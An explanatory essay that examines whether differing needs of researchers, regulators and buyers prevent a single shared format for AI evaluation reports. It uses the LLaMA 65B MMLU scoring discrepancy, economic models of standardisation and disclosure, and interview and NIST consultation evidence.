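# Whether differing needs prevent a single shared format for AI evaluation reports

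## What an AI evaluation report contains and what a single format would mean

An AI evaluation report records how somebody tested an AI model and what they found. It can be a file holding thousands of marked answers, a row in a public ranking, or a long document that a company publishes alongside a new model. Developers, independent testers and government institutes write these reports, and researchers, regulators and corporate buyers read them. The reports have no common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 published results and counted 31 formats among them.

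The natural explanation for the lack of a single format is that readers want different things. A researcher wants enough detail to rerun the test, while a buyer mostly wants to know whether the product will work. If that is the only cause, a single format can't succeed, and people should focus on translating between several. If the real cause is something else, such as companies not wanting to be compared, a single format may be feasible and the obstacle is political.

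### Evaluations, benchmarks and harnesses

An evaluation gives a model an input and applies some rule to grade the output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines its parts. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and testers usually run several because a model's answers vary from run to run. A grader is the logic that scores the attempt, and a transcript is the attempt's complete record.

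A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that different people can give to different models. One well-known benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has multiple-choice questions with four options each in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell.

The word "evaluation" has no settled meaning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI testing. Its paper *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks, but notes that others call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

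A benchmark on its own is only questions and answers. Somebody still has to decide how to word the prompt, how to get an answer out of the model and how to add up the marks. Software called a harness embodies those decisions. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the number of harnesses at more than two dozen, and reports that nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. (Confusingly, an "agent harness" is something else, namely the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. A score for an AI agent belongs to that software and the model together.)

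### One result on its way to a reader

The harness automatically records each result in a raw log, which the tester's own engineers read. Inspect is a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI. According to UK AISI's *eval logs*, an Inspect log contains the details of the task and the model, the settings, every question with the model's output, the correct answer and the score, as well as totals and a count of the text processed. The International Network wants testers to keep much more, including the exact version of the model and of the test code, and the company that served the model, since the same model can perform materially differently from one provider to another. It also wants each log labelled as coming from a debugging run or the final test. Without such details, a log may be impossible to interpret later.

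The score table comes next, in a research paper or on a leaderboard. The developer or the leaderboard's operator writes it, and almost everyone in the field reads it. The table reduces thousands of answers to one number, and someone has to choose the method. For example, if an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends the first kind of measure for tools where one success is enough, and the second for agents that have to be reliable every time. Readers need the log to calculate both, because the table gives only the one its author chose.

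The developer then picks scores for its model report, the public document released with the model, and adds prose about safety testing and intended uses. By this stage a claim can be hard to trace. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines the statement that OpenAI's GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The paper traces the score to accuracy on the advanced-mathematics part of one test in that family, MATH-500, within a bundle of tests from the company Artificial Analysis, but the statement omits most of this detail.

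A report for regulators can contain more than a public one. The developer writes it, sometimes with an outside tester, for a small number of officials. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft for the US agency NIST, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) expect public documents to be less comprehensive than those for regulators, customers or partners, particularly on trade secrets and personal information. Officials may also ask for a different kind of evidence. According to the International Network's summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluations are reproducible and valid, including outside test conditions.

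The buyer's summary is the shortest document, and a vendor or the buyer's own technical staff may write it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Their questions can be very particular. In the International Network's example, a firm with a hiring tool might care most about not missing strong candidates, or about filtering out weak ones, and an MMLU score doesn't measure how well the tool does either task. Buyers and officials also need plain language, so Reuel and colleagues' software reports a missing technical setting as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

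### LLaMA 65B and its two scores

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, scored 63.4 on MMLU. The same model scored far lower on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and users wanted to know why.

Hugging Face's staff ran the same MMLU questions through three evaluation harnesses and described the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* LLaMA 65B scored 63.6 with Meta's adaptation of the code from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley, and 63.7 with Stanford's HELM. It scored 48.8 with the harness behind the leaderboard, which came from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI.

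The prompts were nearly the same. One harness left out a line naming the subject, and two put the word "Question" before the question. The scoring rules had less in common:

- The Berkeley code looks at the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next thing to write, and takes the highest. It ignores anything else the model might have preferred to write.
- HELM lets the model write its answer and checks whether it is the right letter. If the model's favourite continuation is the word "Zygote", it gets no mark, though the Berkeley code might have given it one.
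- The EleutherAI harness, in its version of January 2023, scored each full answer, letter and text together. It added up log *p* over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, where *p* is the probability of each token given everything before it, and took the answer with the highest total. Longer answers tend to lose under this rule unless the tester divides by length.

All three are reasonable ways to mark a multiple-choice test. They also disagree about which model is better, as some of Hugging Face's results show:

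| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon 40B trails both LLaMA models in the first two columns and beats them in the last. GPT-NeoX 20B, which scores barely above guessing under the Berkeley code, gains seven points where LLaMA 65B loses fifteen. So no fixed correction would turn one column into another.

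EleutherAI's contributors rewrote their version of the test to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. That dealt with this gap, but a year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) said that developers were still using non-standard prompts, which made their MMLU scores hard to compare.

### Encoding, content and method

"A single format" could mean a standard for any of three things, and the LLaMA case separates them quite neatly.

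Encoding is how people write results down, including the file type, the field names, and whether a score appears as 0.637 or 63.7. Inspect can store a log as a compact binary file or as JSON, a common text format. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that reads both in the same way. Switching between them does not change the test. Content is what a report must disclose, such as the name and version of the harness. Method is how the tester runs and scores the test.

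If everyone had agreed on one file format before 2023, LLaMA 65B would still have scored both 63.7 and 48.8. But if the format had included a field for the harness, and both parties had filled it in, a reader could have seen the reason at once, without an investigation. Batzner and colleagues, who have built a shared format of this kind, work through this example. They keep both scores as valid records, each labeled with its harness, and decline to say which is correct. A shared format can therefore show why the scores differ, but only with a rule about content that requires the harness to be recorded. Removing the difference required a change of method, which EleutherAI made when it rewrote its code.

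A good record is sometimes enough to reconcile different scores. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues found that one program gave Llama 2 7B, a later Meta model, a perplexity of 5.47 and another gave it 8.79 on the same text. The total prediction error, *L*, was identical, but one program had computed exp(*L* / number of tokens) and the other exp(*L* / number of words). Anyone who has *L* and the two counts can convert either figure to the other. The MMLU scores can't be converted this way because the harnesses tested different things about the model's probabilities. Reconciling them requires rerunning the test or using much more detailed logs.

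One reason not to standardise the method as well is that testers have different purposes. The International Network holds that testers should always mark outputs in the same way, but that how strictly they should fix the prompts and settings depends on the goal. Somebody testing how models respond to a particular prompt needs to hold it constant, while somebody trying to find out the most a model can do has to adapt the prompt to that model, since a poor prompt reveals little about its abilities. Testers also differ in their access to models. The Berkeley rule requires the model's token probabilities, which Hugging Face points out are not always exposed by companies selling access to closed models.

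### Two versions of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that the parties' needs conflict, so no single format can serve everyone. To support it, one must find a field that one party requires and another cannot accept, or a choice that two readers need made in opposite ways. Showing that readers care about different fields is not enough.

In the weak form of the claim, a single format is possible, but differing needs make it more expensive and slow its adoption. The format would need more optional fields, more negotiation and perhaps profiles, which are sets of additions that adapt a common template to one industry or country.

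The strong form looks doubtful for encoding. The two success rates for the 75% agent come from the same log, and Reuel and colleagues show researchers and policymakers different views of identical records. The strong form is more plausible for content, because a regulator's file may contain things that a public document must not. But if the public version is just the regulator's version with some fields removed, one format could cover both. The strong form is most plausible for method, because a single run cannot both hold a prompt fixed and tailor it to each model. But a tester can do two runs at extra cost, which supports only the weak form. NIST (2026) observes that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between applications of AI, which is consistent with both forms.

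There is a trap in the word "need". A company that dislikes being compared with its rivals could be said to "need" a format that prevents comparison, and on that reading the claim can never fail. A need has to mean something narrower: what a party must learn from a report, or demonstrate with one, in order to do its job. The other motives belong among the rival explanations:

- **Incentives:** developers may gain from making their scores hard to compare.
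- **Confidentiality:** the details that would make reports comparable may be trade secrets, or of use to attackers.
- **Immature measurement:** testers may not yet know what a good report should contain.
- **Failure to coordinate:** everyone might gain from a common format, but nobody gains enough to build it alone or adopt it first.

### Telling the explanations apart

If differing needs prevent a shared format, reports should differ by reader. Two developers writing for the same regulator should produce much the same document, and one developer writing for a regulator and for the public should produce two different ones. But in the LLaMA case, three research groups all wanted a score on the same public test and still ended up with different rules. Once somebody noticed the mismatch, EleutherAI's contributors fixed their code while Hugging Face was still writing its post. That looks like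 a failure to coordinate, though this was about the easiest kind of case to fix, with openly available code and no regulator involved.

Both incentives and confidentiality could lead developers to omit information, but we can help distinguish them by looking at what is missing and who omits it. Amironesei and Dunietz tell organisations to leave proprietary information out of public documents, and warn that evaluation results can help malicious users. These concerns may explain why a report omits a model's weak points, but they hardly explain why it would omit temperature, the setting for how much randomness goes into a model's answers. The temperature used in a benchmark run is rarely much of a secret and is easy to record. If developers omit it while outsiders testing the same models include it, confidentiality is a poor explanation. We can also look at how developers respond to outside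 pressure. A developer with a real secret should be willing to give it to a regulator under seal, while one that merely dislikes comparison should disclose little until a law or a large customer insists.

A legal requirement would do little about immature measurement, because testers cannot follow an agreed practice that does not exist. NIST says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". If immature measurement is the main problem, reporting should be most uniform for the oldest and simplest kinds of test and least uniform for tests of AI agents. Consistent with this, the International Network's guidance does not cover agents or "red-team" tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. But MMLU is about as simple as a test can be, and there were still problems with its scores.

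If the lack of a shared format is a coordination failure, the parties should broadly agree when asked what a report should contain, and they should adopt a format quickly once somebody else pays for the tools. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good that no single organisation has enough reason to build, and Reuel and colleagues call the fragmentation "a coordination problem". Both teams build shared infrastructure, so one would expect this diagnosis from them, but their work also provides a way to test it. If free converters are available and the large developers still leave the important fields blank, something other than coordination is holding them back.

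## Economic theory: when users with different needs settle on one standard

Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether and how people with different tastes come to share a standard. They mostly wrote about telephones, typewriters and computers, but their reasoning also applies to report formats. It gives a way to work out how different the parties' needs must be before a single format becomes a mistake.

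The central idea is the network effect, the gain each user of a product gets when other people use it too. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe three sources of this gain. A telephone is more useful the more people it can reach, a popular computer attracts more software, and a popular car is easier to get repaired. A shared report format could bring all three gains. Laboratories could read each other's results directly, programmers would write more tools for the format, and more engineers would know how to use it.

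### Ten organisations and two formats

A standard that suits one user may suit another badly. *Standardization and Variety* (Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, 1986) discusses this trade-off. To illustrate it, suppose ten organisations each need a format for their evaluation reports. Six prefer format A and four prefer format B. Each organisation values its preferred format at 10 and the other at 10 − *d*, so *d* measures how much worse the other format fits. Each additional organisation using the same format adds *b* to that value.

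Suppose everyone starts with the format they prefer. Each user of format B has three fellow users, so B is worth 10 + 3*b* to that user. A user who switches to A alone has six fellow users but a worse fit, so A is worth 10 − *d* + 6*b*. The user therefore switches only if *d* is less than 3*b*.

If all four B users move together, each has nine fellow users and gets 10 − *d* + 9*b*. This is more than 10 + 3*b* if *d* is below 6*b*.

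The A users also gain, because each now has nine fellow users instead of five. Under the split, the total for all ten users is 6(10 + 5*b*) + 4(10 + 3*b*), or 100 + 42*b*. With everyone on A, it is 100 + 90*b* − 4*d*. The single format therefore gives the greater total if *d* is less than 12*b*.

| Misfit *d* | What the B users do | What a single format requires |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3*b* | Each switches on its own | Nothing |
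| 3*b* to 6*b* | Each waits, though all four would gain by moving together | An agreement, or confidence that the others will follow |
| 6*b* to 12*b* | They stay, because they would lose by moving | Compensation from the A users, or a mandate |
| Above 12*b* | They stay | Two formats give the greater total |

Only the second row is a pure coordination failure. In the third row, the B users have good reason to object, because with *b* = 1 and *d* = 9 each of them loses 3 by moving, while each A user gains 4. If every A user paid 2, the total of 12 would exactly cover the B users' losses, and each A user would still gain 2. The A users could also pay in kind, by writing the conversion software or adding the fields that the B users miss.

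Only the last row fits the strong form of the claim, that conflicting needs rule out a single format. Needs differ in every row, since *d* is always above zero. The outcome depends on how large *d* is compared with the gains from sharing.

Those gains grow with the number of users. If *m* organisations prefer A and a smaller number *n* prefer B, the three thresholds are (*m* − *n* + 1)*b*, *mb* and 2*mb*. With 60 and 40 organisations, these are 21*b*, 60*b* and 120*b*, so a single format is possible despite a much larger misfit, and the range in which everybody waits for everybody else is much wider. This somewhat overstates the effect in large groups, because the hundredth fellow user is probably worth less than the third. Katz and Shapiro assume that the gain from each extra user falls towards zero as the network grows.

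### Waiting for somebody else to move

Economists call it excess inertia when users stay with an old standard even though they would be better off moving together to a new one. Farrell and Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that this can't happen if users have identical preferences and know it, but can if they are unsure of one another's preferences.

The ten-organisation model gives the same result when *d* is between 3*b* and 6*b* and the B users decide one after another whether to leave B, each knowing the others' preferences. The last one left on B would have no fellow users, so it would follow the rest. Each earlier user can foresee that those after it will follow, so the first to leave can count on all the others and gains 6*b* − *d*.

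Now suppose the first mover isn't sure the others will follow. If nobody does, it loses *d* − 3*b*. If we assume for simplicity that the others either all follow or all stay, it should move only if the chance of their following is above (*d* − 3*b*)/3*b*. That threshold is one in three when *d* is 4*b*, and two in three when *d* is 5*b*. So four organisations that would all gain from switching may not switch because each has modest doubts about whether the other three would follow.

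Existing users make this worse. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, point out that when a transition has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of temporary incompatibility. The first laboratory to adopt a new report format would have few people to exchange files with, and would probably have to keep producing the old format as well. They also describe the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which newcomers can rush to a new standard without considering the harm to users left on the old one.

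Parties that agree on which format is best can coordinate easily by holding a meeting or agreeing to follow whoever goes first, as Farrell and Simcoe (2011) note in *Four Paths to Compatibility*. Coordination is harder when everyone wants a common standard but each wants it to be their own. The parties can then negotiate in a committee, or each adopt a format and hope the others follow.

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared choosing a standard by committee with leaving the choice to the market. In the committee, nobody commits until the talks end, so each side can hold out, hoping the other gives way. In the market, one side can commit first and the other follow, but if both commit at once they are stuck with two standards. The committee is slower but more likely to end in agreement, and in their model it does better overall, even after accounting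 for the value of speed. A mixture in which talks go on but any member may pre-empt them by committing publicly does better still.

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, a draft of an article published in 2012, measured how long committees took to set standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Simcoe followed 2,601 proposals from 1993 to 2003, and the ones that became standards took 774 days on average. The group's members were at first mostly from academia and government, but companies joined as the internet became a business, and the private-sector share of participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

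Some delay is useful because debate improves proposals, and some comes from technical difficulty, regardless of who participates. To separate these causes from commercial conflict, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the same committees publish without endorsing them as standards. These documents go through the same steps, but nobody has much reason to block them. Relative to this control group, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation (the "suit-to-beard" ratio, calculated from email addresses) added 7.8 days to a standard, so a rise of 30 points would add about eight months.

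In Simcoe's model, talks go on for too long only if members care whose proposal wins and can't cheaply compensate the losers. Neither condition has much to do with what members need from the finished standard. A company may fight for a format because its own products already use it, even though a rival's format would serve just as well. So slow progress by a committee on evaluation reports is only weak evidence that its members need different things.

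### Settling on the wrong format

Users can also all agree on the wrong format. Suppose all ten organisations already use B. One that prefers A would gain *d* by switching alone but lose the benefit of sharing a format with nine others, so none switches while *d* is below 9*b*. Six organisations then use the format they like less, compared with four if everyone used A, so the total benefit is 2*d* lower.

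David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argues that something like this happened to the typewriter keyboard. The QWERTY layout came out of attempts in the 1870s to stop the typebars jamming. The industry standardised on it in the 1890s, when better mechanisms had already largely removed that problem. David gives three conditions for such "lock-in". The parts of the system must match, as typists' skills must match their machines. The system must become cheaper to use as more people adopt it. And investments in it must be hard to reverse, as a typist's training is.

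The economist Brian Arthur and colleagues worked out the mathematics, which can be illustrated with an urn of coloured balls. Somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, making that colour more likely on the next draw. If the advantage of being ahead grows without limit, one colour's share eventually approaches 100%. Nobody can predict at the start which colour it will be, and the earliest draws affect the outcome most.

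Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the history and its significance. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work, but the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found Dvorak typists only 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1995) distinguishes three meanings of "path dependence", the idea that early events shape later outcomes. Two are common and imply no mistake that anyone could have corrected. Margolis and Liebowitz accept that the third would be a real market failure, but think it rests on implausible assumptions.

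I think their reply seriously weakens the keyboard example but does less damage to the mechanism, which requires only that switching is costly and that nobody can organise a joint move.

For evaluation reports, much depends on David's third condition. Manufacturers adapted keyboards to typists because rearranging the keys was much cheaper than retraining the typists. Result files are also easy to change, since a short program can rewrite an old log in a new layout, so lock-in should be weak for encoding. It should be stronger for method, because a laboratory that changes its scoring rule has to rerun its old tests or give up comparing new models with old ones.

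### Translating between formats, or sharing part of one

A converter lets each organisation keep the format it prefers. If it works perfectly and costs *C* in total, the ten organisations together get 100 + 90*b* − *C*. If they all use format A, they get 100 + 90*b* − 4*d*, so the converter is better if *C* is below 4*d*. It must also cost less than 48*b*, or the organisations would do better to stay split without one. Up to that limit, the more their needs differ, the more they should be willing to spend on translation. With *b* = 1, a converter that costs 20 is worse than sharing format A when *d* is 2, but better when *d* is 9.

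Real converters lose some information. If a converter loses a share *q* of the benefit of reading the other group's reports, it beats the single format only if its cost *C* is below 4*d* − 48*bq*. Suppose *q* is a quarter and *b* is 1. When *d* is 9, this limit is 24, compared with 36 for a lossless converter. When *d* is 2, the single format is better even if the converter is free.

A mediocre converter can even do harm. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that the availability of converters sometimes makes market outcomes worse. The ten organisations show one way this can happen. Suppose *d* is 4*b* and a free converter loses half the benefit. Each B user then gets 10 + 6*b* by staying with B, which is more than the 10 + 5*b* it would get if all four moved to A. So the B users stay, and the total is 100 + 66*b*. Without the converter,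 they would have had reason to move together, for a total of 100 + 74*b*.

Somebody also has to pay for the converter. Choi (1993), in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, studied converters that benefit users of both the older and the newer technology, whichever group buys them, so each group would like the other to pay. When users of the older technology are the buyers, they count only their own half of the benefit, and in Choi's basic model they wait twice as long to buy as would be best for everyone. Farrell and Saloner add that a firm that is the only supplier of one of the technologies may have reason to make conversion costly. In the more optimistic model of *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, rival firms agree to supply cheap converters unless network effects are very large, partly because this softens price competition between them.

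Organisations can also share part of a format. The model treats a format as all or nothing, but a report has many fields, and people may disagree about only a few of them. Farrell and Simcoe describe committees that escape deadlock by standardising the parts on which members can compromise and leaving the rest as options. This also makes converters cheaper to build.

Standardizing only part of the format can change the answer. Suppose *d* is 14*b*, so that two formats look better than one, and a core of basic fields, such as the model's name and version, the test and the score, provides 80% of the network benefit but causes only 20% of the misfit. (These percentages are invented.) For the core alone, the misfit is 3.5 times the benefit per fellow user, which puts it in the second row of the table, where an agreement is enough. For the remaining fields the ratio is 56, and nobody should try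 to unify them. The best outcome is one core with two sets of additions. If most of the benefit came from the disputed fields, though, the shared core would be easy to agree on but would provide little benefit.

### Developers who gain from staying apart

Unlike the organisations discussed so far, which all gain from having fellow users, a company may lose from compatibility because it helps rivals. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when compatibility would benefit society as a whole, while small or little-known firms tend to favour it.

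In their model, customers form expectations about how large each network will be, firms choose how much to sell, and in equilibrium the expectations are correct. A firm's price is *A* + *v*(*y*) − *z*, where *A* is the most any customer would pay for the product without a network, *v*(*y*) is the extra customers pay for a network of size *y*, and *z* is the total sold by all firms. Production costs nothing, and each firm's best choice is to sell a quantity equal to its price, so its profit is its sales squared. The customers' combined gain is *z*²/2.

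Suppose, using made-up numbers, that *A* is 10 and that customers will pay 12 extra for a network of 11 and 14 extra for a network of 16. If two firms are incompatible and everybody expects the first to dominate, the first sells 11 units at a price of 11 and the second sells none. If they become compatible, they share one network and each sells 8 units at a price of 8.

| | Incompatible | Compatible |
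|---|---|---|
| Leading firm's profit | 121 | 64 |
| Rival's profit | 0 | 64 |
| Customers' gain | 60.5 | 128 |
| Total | 181.5 | 256 |

Compatibility takes nearly half the leader's profit, so the leader will refuse it unless the rival pays. The rival could barely afford to, because the firms' joint profit rises by only 7. If compatibility cost the two firms 20, they would reject it even with such payments, although it would leave everyone together 54.5 better off. Most of the gain goes to the customers, who don't take part in the decision.

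The same thing can happen with evaluation reports, because people who read them probably gain more from a common format than people who write them. Suppose that the ten organisations are all writers, and that outside readers would gain *R* in total from a single format. A single format is then best for writers and readers taken together if *d* is below 12*b* + *R*/4, but writers bargaining among themselves will adopt one only if *d* is below 12*b*. With *b* = 1 and *R* = 20, they would keep two formats for any *d* between 12 and 17, even though a single format would be better for society. A regulator or a large customer can impose a standard in such cases. Farrell and Simcoe consider speed the main advantage of imposing a standard, but warn that whoever imposes it may be self-interested or may pick a poor technology.

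The analogy with Katz and Shapiro's leader isn't exact, because their firms sell products that customers use together, whereas a report format affects what customers know about the products. A developer whose model is the best may welcome comparison, because the scores would show it. Developers whose reputations are better than their results have the most to lose.

A developer may also want compatibility in one part of a report and not in another. Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, explain that every firm in a network industry must choose whether to fight to establish its own standard or accept a common one and compete within it. Firms in the same industry may prefer different options. Farrell and Simcoe observe that firms typically like to standardise the components that complement their own technology and leave room for differences where they have an advantage. A developer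 might therefore welcome a shared file format, which saves its engineers work, but resist a common rule for choosing prompts, which would remove its freedom to show its model at its best.

A firm's power to block compatibility depends on how compatibility is achieved. Katz and Shapiro note that any firm can veto a standard that needs its participation, whereas a single firm can build an adapter without the others' consent. Outsiders can likewise convert a developer's published results into a common format without its consent, although they can't convert details it never published.

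### When silence counts against a developer

A well-known argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out in 1981, implies that developers will publish those details anyway. Suppose that model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it for free, and that buyers pay what they expect a model to be worth. If all developers stay silent, buyers assume a quality of 50, so every developer above 50 has a reason to publish. Once they have, buyers assume the silent ones average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until only the developer of the very worst model has nothing to gain from publishing, so buyers' suspicion leads all the others to disclose without a law requiring it.

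The argument depends on its assumptions, and several look doubtful for AI evaluations.

Disclosure may cost money or reveal secrets. If the loss from publishing is 10, a developer with quality *t* compares *t* − 10 with the average quality of the silent group. For the developer at the borderline, that average is *t*/2, so the borderline is 20. Developers above it publish, and the bottom fifth stay silent.

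Buyers may also not know whether a silent developer has any results to withhold. If only half the developers have tested their models, silence is much less damning, because it often comes from a developer of average quality that never ran the test. The borderline quality *t* has to equal the average of the silent group, which gives *t* + *t*²/200 = 50, or *t* of about 41. A developer whose tested model falls below 41 can therefore stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test. Similarly, if some developers have good reasons to keep a detail confidential, others can pretend that they do too.

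Buyers also have to notice when a developer has left something out. In a long model report with dozens of scores, a reader may not realise that a particular test or setting is missing. The developer can choose which tests to publish, and under which settings, so the report may give too favourable an impression even if everything in it is true.

Finally, everyone has to agree on which disclosures are good news, as they do for most scores. But a temperature of 0.7 is neither better nor worse than one of 0.2, so no developer gains by revealing its setting first, and the chain of disclosures never starts. Market pressure should therefore be better at getting developers to disclose headline scores than the settings that make scores comparable.

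A common format would help with the third problem, unnoticed gaps, because readers can easily see when a developer leaves a required field blank. A developer that benefits from gaps therefore has a motive to oppose the format, or to ask that the fields it would rather leave blank be optional, regardless of what it needs from evaluation reports.

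## Interviews and consultations: what developers, regulators and users ask for

One way to find out whether people need different things from evaluation reports is to ask them. Reuel and colleagues did this between February and April 2026, while building Evaluation Cards, their software for displaying published results from many sources in one layout. They interviewed 12 people from nine organisations in North America, Europe and Asia. (The abstract says ten, but the list of participants has 12 entries.)

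Six participants work in industry, four in government, and two in civil society or academia. Most evaluate models professionally. No participant's job description mentions buying AI for a company or enforcing rules against developers, so the study provides little evidence about these two important groups of readers.

The interviewers mostly asked about reading reports, including what participants were trying to decide when they looked at results, the minimum detail they needed, and what was usually missing. The interview guide has no question about what a participant's own organisation would refuse to publish. The interviews can therefore show that readers want different things, but not whether differing needs prevent a single shared format.

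Participants came from the interviewers' networks and knew their answers would help develop Evaluation Cards. They also tried the tool and rated it. One called the time it saved "huge." People tend to be polite about a tool in front of its makers. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed critical views. The study also didn't observe anyone using evaluation results to make a real decision.

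### Who comments on draft standards

When companies comment on draft standards, they are more open about what they would rather not publish. In September and October 2025 they responded to two NIST outlines, one for a standard on testing AI and one for a standard on documenting datasets and models (*Extended Outline*, 2025). NIST also took comments on a draft guide to benchmark evaluations until 31 March 2026.

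These letters are a form of lobbying, so it matters who sent them. Two industry bodies speak for large AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, wrote *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), where TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The Business Software Alliance (2025) is a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. Richards (2025) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses more generally. Members of these groups would have to fill in whatever fields the standard contains, so the groups have an interest in keeping its demands modest.

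Hugging Face (2025) wants NIST to build on model cards, which its own platform uses. The two people who signed its letter, Avijit Ghosh and Irene Solaiman, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, so the letter isn't independent support for that project.

Other comments come from people who read reports or want to scrutinise developers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators report measures of reliability that the Princeton researchers developed. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, wants documentation that outsiders can use to hold developers to account, according to a summary of its comment by the civil society project CADE, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

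The requests differ in six ways:

| Difference | Requests that pull apart | What a common format would need |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Every setting and every run, or only what matters for a decision | Optional fields |
| Presentation | Numbers and field names, or plain sentences | Two views of one record |
| Confidentiality | Proof that a model never saw the test questions, or silence about training data | Restricted access, and sometimes a trusted checker |
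| Misuse | Full transcripts, or nothing that helps an attacker | Restricted access for some tests |
| Cost to small developers | Repeated runs, or a form that a small team can fill in | A short list of required fields |
| Type of model or test | Fields for biological risk, housing bias or agents | Profiles |

For each of these problems, it helps to ask whether two formats would solve it. If a developer refuses to disclose something, for example, it will be missing from both.

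### Detail and presentation

Technical and policy participants agreed on more than might be expected from their jobs. Eleven of the 12 raised reproducibility, meaning whether someone else could rerun the test. The exception was a policy assistant working in EU politics. This count involves a little guesswork because the labels in the text don't quite match those in the list of participants. Ten participants, including all five on the policy side, discussed how a single score hides the results for its parts, such as algebra and geometry within a mathematics test. So policy readers apparently want more than a headline number. But three of the five policy participants also do technical work, which may explain some of the agreement.

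The groups had different priorities. Four technical participants wanted more openness about methods and scoring. Policy participants cared more about whether a score came with enough documentation to interpret it, and all of them asked whether the developer or someone independent had reported the score. They also all said that officials have little time and need clear takeaways. That is a difference in presentation, which two views of the same record can handle.

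Reuel and colleagues say their interviews revealed which missing fields stop a reader from using a result and which would merely enrich it, but their appendices on the interviews and the fields don't sort the fields this way. The nearest substitute is the short list of fields their software checks when deciding whether to flag a result as hard to reproduce. For an ordinary benchmark, the list has only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, it adds the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Information about the benchmark's purpose, intended uses and known limitations counts only towards a separate completeness score. The list reflects the designers' judgment, informed by the interviews, and isn't a tally of what participants said. But if the list is roughly right, the fields readers can't do without are few and easy to record, and nearly everyone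 wants them.

The list of fields that only enrich a report could be very long. Reuel and colleagues also reviewed 52 papers from 2020 to 2025 and extracted 730 recommendations about evaluation. About 44% concerned reporting and transparency, more than any other stage of evaluation. The resulting checklist even includes a "positionality statement" about the designers' social background and political commitments. Few corporate buyers would want this statement, but the rest could easily ignore it.

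Seven of the papers contained frameworks for carrying out evaluations, and all seven clearly covered design and development. Only two clearly covered publishing the results, and only one clearly covered what happens to an evaluation afterwards. The frameworks appear to overlap partially rather than contradict each other, though the reviewers did record conflicting recommendations, which they didn't try to resolve.

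Two reviewers independently labelled each recommendation as being about evaluation, audits, governance or something else, and they agreed 96.7% of the time. Since 82% of the recommendations were about evaluation, random labelling in the same proportions would have produced about 69% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.967 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.69), or about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coding was therefore consistent, but the literature has gaps. Of the 52 papers, 38 addressed developers, 12 addressed policymakers, and only one addressed users.

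Princeton University researchers recommend reporting how much results vary between runs on the same task, as well as the worst outcomes, neither of which a single average shows. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly.

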